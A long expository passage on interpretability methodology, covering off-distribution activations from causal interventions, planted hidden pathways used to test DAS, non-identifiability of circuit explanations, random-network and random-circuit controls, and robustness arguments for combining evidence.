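The patch in the copying network worked by setting h₂ to a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily ordinary interventions create such off-distribution activations. Suppose a model's natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of one natural activation, (*r*, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, *r*), the patched activation is (*r*, *r*). This lies outside the disc, at a distance of √2 × *r* from the centre. The paper proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce unnatural combinations for nearly any shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which already contains every combination of its coordinates.

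The same thing happens in practice. The paper compared natural and altered activations for DAS, for patches that add the average difference between two groups of prompts, and for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a large set of learned features. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than two natural samples differed from each other.

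This doesn't invalidate the methods, since some of these changes are harmless. Moving along a disconnected direction doesn't change the output. If later layers respond only to a value's sign, changing it from 3 to 1 makes no difference, even if 1 never occurs in that context.

A change is pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. The paper gives the example of a network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is above zero. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, but never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changes the network's decision to A. For one of the two class B inputs, however, only the third unit is active after the patch. The output supports the hypothesis that the vector carries the class, but the network reached its decision through a unit that natural class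 A inputs never activate.

Moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations turns off the third unit and reverses the decision. But the same correction reverses the decision for the other class B input, where the patch had worked through the first unit, so it can also remove legitimate successes.

An intervention can change a network in ways that are visible only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the patched network chooses class A as long as a context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it chooses a third class, which it wouldn't choose in that range without the patch. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this.

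Whether a change is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. If an intervention works through a hidden pathway, that undermines the claim that the model normally uses the vector, but not necessarily the claim that the vector can control the output.

One possible remedy is to add a penalty to DAS training that pulls patched activations towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the difference from natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. But patched activations that are closer to natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway.

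### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason. To create cases where this is known, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) added hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia, and Qwen2.5-7B). The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

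Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer. Its threshold is slightly above the highest value that any of the test prompts produces, so it is silent on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the activation past the threshold switches the unit on. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, half of them designed to push towards one of the two answers. They used four designs:

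- new units that are normally silent
- extra input to one existing neuron
- extra input spread over 64 existing neurons
- extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, with each one kept within its natural range

In the last design, only the combination of values is unnatural, so checking neurons one by one finds nothing wrong.

Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions and repeated each with the planted units switched off. If an intervention produced the predicted answer only with the units on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

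### Why distance is a poor warning

The obvious warning sign is a patched activation that lies far from all natural ones. Liu and Chen measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. They scored each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

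On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than guessing. Successes that used planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that when a pathway favours the predicted answer, a small, typical-looking change is enough to produce it, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. They chose the strength of the pathways, so naturally occurring ones might behave differently. Researchers can't simply reverse the warning, because on the verb task in the Pythia models the distances were close to uninformative, at 0.47 to 0.62.

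Their alternative tests the layers after the intervention. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the intervention with every neuron clamped to its range, so that a neuron above the maximum gets the maximum value. The score is the loss in the model's preference for its answer:

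score = (logit difference without clamping − logit difference with clamping) / typical natural logit difference

The formula assumes that the logit difference is positive for the chosen answer, and negative scores count as zero. If an intervention produces a logit difference of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and the typical difference is 3, then the score is 1. This means abnormal neuron activity added as much to the logit difference as the model's typical total.

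The table gives the range of AUROCs across all the models and both tasks.

| Warning score | At least one neuron outside its range | Every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping each neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving activity towards natural patterns, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The clamping test works well on the first three designs, but Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check because the test measures exactly the kind of abnormality those designs create. The design that keeps neurons within their ranges is more informative, and the test often performed close to chance on it. Moving the activity towards natural patterns beforehand helped in the larger models, except on the gender task in Qwen. The test also does not cover attention heads or any token position but the last, and self-repair,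 in which later layers compensate for the clamping, can distort its score.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

DAS training rewards any direction that produces the predicted output, whatever mechanism is responsible. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with one of the first three kinds of pathway. In 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions, the planted units supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. The interventions used prompts that DAS hadn't trained on, so testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem.

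On the verb task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but between 46 and 76 per cent in the two largest models. Liu and Chen think DAS is less likely to use a shortcut when the model's own signal is strong and easy to find.

They also tried a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 main directions in which the activations vary, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. This version should fail if the real signal lies in the excluded directions. On the gender task with the same three kinds of pathway, it still succeeded in 8 to 26 per cent of cases. In GPT-2, all of these successes depended mainly on planted units.

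In GPT-2, they reduced the problem by penalising DAS for producing unnatural activity in later layers. On the gender task, the share of ordinary DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. The penalty did not fix this for restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still relied almost entirely on the planted pathways, because a penalty can steer training towards the model's own mechanism only if the search is allowed to find it.

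These results don't measure how often models naturally contain such shortcuts. Liu and Chen built the pathways to be easy to exploit, so the 81 to 100 per cent describes what DAS does when a convenient shortcut exists.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways and counted how many successful interventions scored above 1. For ordinary patching, adding average differences and DAS, the share was at most 0.8 per cent in every model and task. Restricted DAS gave similar results in GPT-2 and Pythia. In the larger Pythia model, none of the 2,232 successes with restricted DAS scored above 1 when only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction were excluded.

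Qwen was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1 when restricted DAS could not use the main direction, and 47 of 155 did when it could not use the four main directions, or about 30 per cent in each case. On the gender task, the share was 12 to 14 per cent. All of these cases came from one layer at the last token, so they are not fully independent. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no known mechanism to check them against, and clamping can exaggerate how much a decision depends on abnormal activity.

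The near-zero results are reassuring only about the kinds of wrong-mechanism success that the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the test detected 80 to 94 per cent of these successes at the same threshold when some neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6 per cent when all neurons stayed within it. The results are therefore good evidence that ordinary interventions on these tasks rarely depend on pushing individual neurons out of their natural range, but they tell us almost nothing about whether the interventions depend on unnatural combinations of normal values.

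Liu and Chen's results do not settle the dispute over MLP layers, because they intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS. The misleading direction in GPT-2 was inside an MLP.

An invented example illustrates how much a clean result should raise confidence. A researcher gives her hypothesis a 20 per cent chance of being right. She expects DAS to succeed 80 per cent of the time if it is right and, because of possible shortcuts, 50 per cent of the time if it is wrong, so a success raises her confidence to only 29 per cent. She then runs the clamping test. Suppose that genuine successes always pass, that half of false successes involve abnormal neurons, and that the test catches 90 per cent of those but none of the others. A false success then has a 55 per cent chance of passing, so a pass raises her confidence to 42 per cent.

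### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

DAS looks for the hypothesised variables after rotating the activations, but the theory behind it permits any reversible transformation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction to linear transformations such as rotations. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, it is then possible to match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, and another is that the later layers can produce every possible output. (They also define a match in such a way that the network and the algorithm must agree on ordinary inputs.)

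This happens roughly because the transformation can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Since every input leaves a distinct activation, a flexible enough transformation can map each activation to the value the algorithm would compute for that input, and map that value back to an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy is then due to the transformation's flexibility and gives no evidence about the network.

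In experiments, flexible transformations reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the IOI task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also reached over 80 per cent in small random networks on the equality task used to introduce DAS. In trained Pythia models too small to solve the IOI task, they still matched the IOI algorithm to the model.

Researchers could avoid the problem by allowing only linear transformations, but there is good evidence that models store some information non-linearly, which a linear search may miss. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Even a linear transformation can mislead, as the direction in the copying network shows.

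They found that as training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for perfect accuracy on the IOI task. This suggests the problem can be partly solved by running the same kind of transformation on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scores much lower, a high score on the trained model can still be evidence. If the untrained copy also reaches 100 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the score provides no evidence.

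### Which interventions need which checks

The risk is highest when researchers learn an intervention from data, make it much larger than natural variation, or choose it because it worked. Patching a whole component with its activations from a similar prompt carries less risk, although those activations can still combine unnaturally with the rest of the model's.

A researcher who has learned a direction should remove the part of it that later components can't read and check whether the effect remains. She should also patch the whole component. If that has no effect but patching a direction inside the component has a large one, she needs a reason to think that signals within the component cancel out before she credits it. Learning the direction in the residual stream avoids the specific problem with MLP layers. If she uses a non-linear transformation, she should report its score on an untrained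 network.

Large interventions include steering vectors and patches that multiply a difference. Some published experiments have multiplied feature values by up to 15. When Liu and Chen scaled up the patch in the models with planted pathways, it often activated those pathways even along directions that DAS had learned before the pathways were added. A researcher should therefore repeat the intervention using a difference as large as those found between real prompts. If the effect appears only at larger sizes, she can claim control over the output but has little evidence about the natural mechanism. If it appears at both sizes, she should still clamp the later neurons to their natural ranges and see how much of the effect remains.

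A researcher who tries many layers, subspaces and strengths and reports the best combination is running a search much like DAS, even if each intervention is simple. She should report how many combinations she tried, and apply the clamping test to the best one and to some ordinary patches at the same place. In Qwen, this comparison made the restricted DAS results look suspicious because whole-activation patches at the same layer and token produced no scores above 1.

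## Testing against rival explanations and random controls

Even when an intervention works through the model's own mechanism, several incompatible explanations may predict its result equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. To choose between them, a researcher can look for interventions where their predictions differ. She can also compare her explanation with ones she knows are false, such as a random circuit of the same size.

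### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, because nobody can list every explanation of a large model. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found that 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each of these circuits by listing the ways its neurons could act as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", consistent with their activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

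They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tried only two logical formulas for XOR, and both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The formulas could be matched to groups of neurons in 159 different ways.

In another XOR network of the same size, one neuron can be read in two ways. The neuron's activation takes one value when both inputs are 1, another when both are 0, and a third when they differ. Reading it as a logic gate requires a cut-off between "0" and "1", and two cut-offs work. With the cut-off at 0.987, the neuron holds the XOR answer, and the output neuron can copy it. With the cut-off at 0.777, the neuron indicates only that the inputs aren't both 1, and the output neuron gets the answer from a neighbouring neuron.

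As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decrease levelled off after four functions.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement in some ways. Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a connection that makes no difference, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. But the searches also missed some explanations, because the larger ones skipped the densest circuits and none of the circuit-first searches covered gates spread over several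 neurons. Preferring simpler explanations still left more than one.

### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The network therefore copies X to its output through two pathways, either of which would be enough on its own.

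The researcher scores a circuit for faithfulness by setting everything outside it to 0 and comparing the circuit's output with the network's. She can also set one component of the intact network to 1 and check whether the circuit predicts the result. A circuit that leaves out a component predicts that changing that component will have no effect. The table shows how often each circuit is wrong if X is 1 in half of the cases.

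| Circuit | Ordinary runs | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits have perfect faithfulness, and testing more ordinary inputs will never distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which no principled preference can break because they play identical roles. It also discards the only circuit that includes both pathways.

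Intervening on A and B separately shows that a circuit with only one of them doesn't match the network. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Both are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value the component would have when X is 1.

Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. This guarantee is less useful for partial results, where no explanation fits perfectly and the best-scoring one can change as the researcher adds tests. In a large model, she also doesn't know which interventions will distinguish the pathways, because a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts. If she has run only the faithfulness test, she should report that either pathway is sufficient and that her data fit all three circuits.

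### Random circuits of equal size

Researchers can test a circuit only against the rivals they have thought of, but they can also check whether a randomly chosen circuit would have scored as well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a set of formal tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four by hand: the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, and the induction and Docstring circuits in smaller transformers.

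For the sufficiency test, they built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit had a chosen number of connections. They then counted how many were less faithful than the published circuit. The published circuit passed if this count was high enough to conclude, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that it would beat a random circuit more than 90 per cent of the time. With 100 random circuits, the count had to be at least 96.

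The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even random circuits 90 per cent the size of the whole model. The other two circuits did better than random circuits 30 per cent the size of the model. Larger random circuits are more likely to contain the whole published circuit, and those that do should perform about as well as it does. The size at which random circuits perform as well as the published circuit is therefore not enough on its own to measure the published circuit's quality.

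These results are strong evidence against the idea that any circuit of the same size would have done as well, but much weaker evidence against rivals that resemble the published circuit. A circuit with only half the right components, and wrong ones in place of the rest, might also beat nearly every random circuit. To test against that rival, a researcher can replace only part of her circuit at random, as Geng and colleagues did when they studied faithfulness scores.

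### Which published circuits passed stricter tests

Shi and colleagues also tested three properties that an ideal circuit would have:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit performs the task as well as the full model.
- **Independence:** once the circuit has been removed, the output of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's output.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary connections.

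| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality test has its own random control. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was useless, and measured the effect of removing one of the path's connections. If removing an original connection has no more effect than that, the original connection is probably unnecessary. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's without reducing faithfulness.

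All 26 heads in the IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' more lenient minimality test. The results are compatible, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections aren't.

If a circuit fails these tests, we should be less confident that it is complete and contains nothing superfluous. Failure is much weaker evidence against the claim that the circuit accounts for most of the behavior it is meant to explain, because a circuit that did would probably fail too. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits don't meet the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

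Passing isn't conclusive either, because a circuit passes when the test fails to detect a fault. With too little data, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real faults.

Comparisons with random controls can also mislead. Removing each of the four published circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the published circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened when activations from altered prompts replaced the original ones, but not when zeros did. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

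### Networks with random weights

Random circuits control for the choice of components within a trained model. Networks with random weights control for the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for comparing a trained network with randomised ones:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the trained network is no different from the randomised ones. If none of 20 randomised networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the control can take fairly little compute.

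The paper applies the test to probes, using 100 randomised networks each time. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies at any layer. Probes for the grammatical category of a word, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers. They could fail in the other layers even if those layers contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the initial token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

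The choice of what to randomise therefore determines which rival explanation the test can exclude. For a third task, predicting the coordinates of places from their names, the paper kept the starting vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised only its layers. The starting vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the output of the last random layer still gave about 0.38. The trained layers improved slightly on the starting vectors. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited its layers with information that was already in the starting vectors.

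None of these controls can exclude another mechanism that the model acquired in training, since a randomised network doesn't contain that mechanism either.

### Comparing one circuit with another

Researchers also compare circuits to find out whether two models, or two kinds of input, share a mechanism. These comparisons need random controls too. Sheng and Fu (2026) found this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, where they trained two transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, one ordinary and one with three quarters of its weights fixed at zero. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of items in both divided by the number in either.

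The overlap between the two models' top ten attention heads was 0.67, which would suggest a shared mechanism, but most of it came from the software choosing among many tied heads in the order they were listed. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap for groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline that took the connections' scores into account.

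Even a high overlap may be no better than chance. Two circuits extracted from the same model had an overlap between 0.78 and 0.80, but for the model with mostly zero weights, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77.

Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D", the model sees "A B C" again and must predict "D". They grouped tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, then searched for circuits with ACDC, a program that removes connections that have little effect on the output. They ran it three times for each band and three times for a mixed sample in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

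The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Much of the variation came from the search, since repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits. Three other results weaken the case that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band improved performance on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked.

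A negative result like this is informative only if the tests would have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of them, direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit comparison found the difference. But on the original task, the tests could have missed an advantage of less than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests also didn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

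The tests had to keep only the connections that ACDC selected, because keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. The higher accuracy made many circuits look faithful and hid the differences between them.

Circuits can work on each other's inputs even when the network has more than one mechanism. In the two-pathway example, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both work on every input. The shared connections are better evidence of a single mechanism, because the A-only and B-only circuits have none in common.

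Mahale found that the median pair of IOI circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections, but these circuits may still implement the same algorithm in different places. If many circuits in different locations all copy a token from the same earlier position, we can become more confident in the copying algorithm while still having little confidence in any one list of connections. This reasoning doesn't rule out all the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, since many of those are different algorithms for the same circuit.

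### What a finite experiment can certify

Some claims about a mechanism remain uncertain however many tests a researcher runs, while others need only a few. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a formula that separates the two:

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim. D* is the average evidence per trial, under the best available choice of experiments, that separates the true mechanism from the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. In the two-pathway example, the circuit with A and the circuit with both components predict the same output on every ordinary run, so D* is zero until the researcher intervenes.

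Suppose a researcher wants to show that swapping a set of heads gives the predicted output more than 95 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of error. If the true rate is 99 per cent, D* is about 0.025 and she needs at least 121 swaps. If the true rate is 96 per cent, D* falls to about 0.0011 and she needs at least 2,700. He and colleagues found that real tests of such claims took 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum.

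They then audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, registering each claim and its expected cost range in advance. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits and one claim about a mechanism for refusing requests. The cost fell within the registered range for 89 per cent of the certified circuit claims.

This is consistent with the finding that many explanations can fit. A typical certified claim is that some set of at most two or three heads carries a task variable, with a success rate above a stated threshold. Other sets may also carry the variable, and the claim doesn't specify the algorithm that uses it. The certificate also applies only to the chosen prompts and interventions, and it can't rule out that swaps succeed through unnatural activations.

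The smallest sufficient set can vary even between models that behave alike. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All of them were perfectly accurate, but with a threshold of 90 per cent, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture needed two each. (The IOI circuit's 26 heads are the answer to a different question, namely which heads can perform the task when the others are ablated.)

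### Choosing the next intervention

A researcher can choose her next intervention by listing the explanations that fit her results so far, writing down what each predicts for the interventions she could run, and picking one where the predictions differ. The best choice is often not the one with the largest expected effect.

Suppose that A and B both copy the input X exactly, and that the output equals X as well. Three explanations fit:

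- **Chain:** B gets its value from A, and the output copies B.
- **Bystander:** A and B both read X, but the output depends only on B.
- **Two pathways:** A and B both read X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1.

On ordinary inputs, all three networks have the same outputs and the same activations in A and B, so reading those activations can't tell the networks apart. The table gives the output each explanation predicts when X is 0.

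| Intervention | Chain | Bystander | Two pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting B to 1 changes the output every time, but all three explanations predict this. Setting A to 1 separates the bystander explanation from the other two. The chain and two-pathway explanations make the same predictions for each of these edits and differ only when the researcher sets A to 1 and prevents B from responding.

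He and colleagues built real networks with the same property. Two networks, each with five noisy units, differ in how reliable their two hidden units are, but recordings of the other three units have the same statistics, however long the recordings are. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen value just once makes the two networks' recordings differ.

Interventions on language models rarely succeed every time, so rival explanations have to predict success rates. Suppose one explanation predicts success in 90 per cent of swaps and the other in 10 per cent. If the first is right, it should take about two swaps on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in its favour. If the predictions are 60 and 50 per cent, it takes about 150. A researcher with a limited budget will usually learn more by looking for an intervention for which the rivals' predictions are further apart than by repeating one for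 which they are close.

The predictions must also account for ways the tests can mislead. In the last row of the table, holding B at 0 while A is 1 may put the model in an off-distribution state, and a backup component may respond. She can treat each possibility as a rival explanation and add a control that separates it from the others, such as holding B at 0 without changing A. If she can't run an intervention that separates two explanations, she should report both.

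## Combining results from different methods

Several methods together can sometimes distinguish between two explanations when no single intervention can. A few weak results from different methods can also add up to a strong case. The strength of that case depends on whether the methods would fail for different reasons, because tests that share a flaw may all support the same false hypothesis.

### The argument from agreement

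Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a conclusion robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of measuring or deriving it. He describes four steps:

1. Find independent ways of reaching the conclusion.
2. Look for what their results have in common.
3. Work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain the cases where it breaks down.

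He supports the strategy with a calculation. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The probability that the whole argument is sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so it is less reliable than any single step. But if three such arguments, independent of one another, lead to the same conclusion, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent.

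The standard example comes from physics. Stegenga (2012) recounts in *Rerum Concordia Discors* that Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) from Brownian motion, radioactive decay, X-ray diffraction and other phenomena. The values were consistent, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules didn't exist. The example is convincing partly because the methods agreed on a number, since two tests that can only pass or fail are much more likely to agree by luck.

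Wimsatt credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with doing more than anyone else to develop the idea. In 1959, Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures have convergent validity if different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity if measures of different traits don't agree merely because they share a method. If a questionnaire's scores for honesty and courage correlate as strongly as two separate measures of honesty do, the questionnaire itself may be producing much of the correlation. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who finds a variable in some layer should check whether her method also appears to find unrelated variables there.

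Epidemiologists such as Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith recommend a similar strategy called triangulation, which compares studies whose main biases are unrelated. Stegenga gives the example of case-control studies and randomised trials. A case-control study compares people who have a condition with people who don't, and it can mislead if the researchers choose the two groups badly. A randomised trial avoids that bias, but its participants may be unlike ordinary patients. If both find the same effect, neither bias alone can explain the agreement.

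### The cost of one shared flaw

Suppose a researcher gives her hypothesis a 20 per cent chance of being true. Each of her three tests passes with probability 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the tests are independent, three passes have a likelihood ratio of 3.5³, or about 43, and raise her confidence to 91 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes all of them pass whether or not the hypothesis is true:

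P(three passes, if true) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7³ = 0.409

P(three passes, if false) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.107

The likelihood ratio falls to 3.8 and her confidence reaches only 49 per cent. Three passes would be very rare for a false hypothesis without the flaw, so even a small chance of the flaw accounts for most of the ways she could get them. More tests of the same kind don't help:

| Passes, with no failures | Confidence if the tests are independent | Confidence with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
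|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 39% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 91% | 49% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 24% |

In the last column, her confidence falls after the second pass. Even a true hypothesis should fail about three tests in ten, so a long run without failures starts to suggest that the flaw exists. After three passes, the probability of the flaw has risen from 10 to 60 per cent.

A fourth test that can't have the flaw is much more useful. If it is as accurate as the others and also passes, her confidence rises from 49 to 77 per cent. A pass from a fourth test that might share the flaw would instead lower it to 44 per cent.

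She can also run the original three tests on a hypothesis she knows to be false. If the flaw makes everything pass, this hypothesis will pass all three, so if it fails even one, she can rule out the flaw and return to 91 per cent. But this works only if the flaw would affect the false hypothesis too. For example, testing a random attention head won't reveal that the variable she is studying always changes together with another one in her prompts.

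Even real agreement can mislead when methods share the same faulty assumptions. Wimsatt's main example is group selection, in which evolution favours some whole groups over others. Nearly all mathematical models, from both supporters and sceptics of the idea, implied that it would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade found strong group selection in experiments on flour beetles. He examined twelve of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The models' agreement had looked like independent support because they differed in most other respects.

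### When varied evidence supports less

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann described cases in which repeating one test supports a hypothesis more than using two different tests. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new test is reliable, meaning that it always gives the right answer. If it is unreliable, a hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time, whether or not it is true. For a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 20 per cent, passing two different tests of this kind raises confidence to 75 per cent. Passing the same test twice raises it to 87 per cent, because a hypothesis would rarely pass an unreliable test twice, so the second pass is also evidence that the test is reliable.

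Passing the same test a second time raises confidence only if an unreliable test makes random errors. A test with a systematic error would pass again for the same reason, so confidence would stay at 47 per cent. Most of the flaws that worry interpretability researchers are systematic, such as a misleading direction or an unsuitable replacement value, so repeating a single method will rarely add much confidence.

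Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two senses of independence. Evidence can come from different materials, assumptions or theories, or it can be probabilistically independent. They argue that the first kind isn't enough to justify a robustness argument. An invented example shows why. Suppose the hypothesis is that exactly one of two heads, A and B, carries a name, with equal chances for each. If the hypothesis is false, neither head carries the name with probability 0.8, and both do with probability 0.2. Suppose also that patching a head succeeds exactly when that head carries the name. A successful patch of A has probability 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, so it supports the hypothesis. The same is true of B, but if both patches succeed, both heads carry the name and the hypothesis is false.

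In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach favours an account based on elimination, in which a new method adds variety if it can rule out another explanation of the earlier results. He argues that probabilistic independence doesn't capture the relevant kind of variety either. The elimination account suits interpretability well because researchers can rarely calculate how independent two methods are, but they can often name the artefact that worries them and choose a test it wouldn't affect.

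Stegenga considers several ways to define different kinds of evidence and reaches a similar conclusion, that two tests need to differ in their doubtful assumptions. They can share hundreds of harmless ones, such as that the computer multiplies correctly. He adds that there is probably no general rule for identifying the doubtful assumptions, so researchers have to do it case by case.

### Shared flaws among interpretability methods

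Several common combinations of tests are less independent than they look.

| What the tests share | How they can agree wrongly | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts | Another variable changes whenever the hypothesised one does | Prompts that separate the two variables |
| The same learned subspace | A direction that activates a dormant pathway works for both patching and steering | Evidence that doesn't use the learned direction |
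| The same replacement values | Misleading values make a component look important in every ablation | Replacements from other sources, or no replacement at all |
| The same selection step | Heads that scored well partly by luck score well again on the same data | Fresh inputs and a fixed list of heads |

One unsuitable choice of method could have distorted all of the IOI circuit's scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and the same kind of prompts for all three tests and never ablated the MLPs. Their prompts with an extra mention of Mary are more independent evidence, because the model's errors on them didn't depend on any replacement value.

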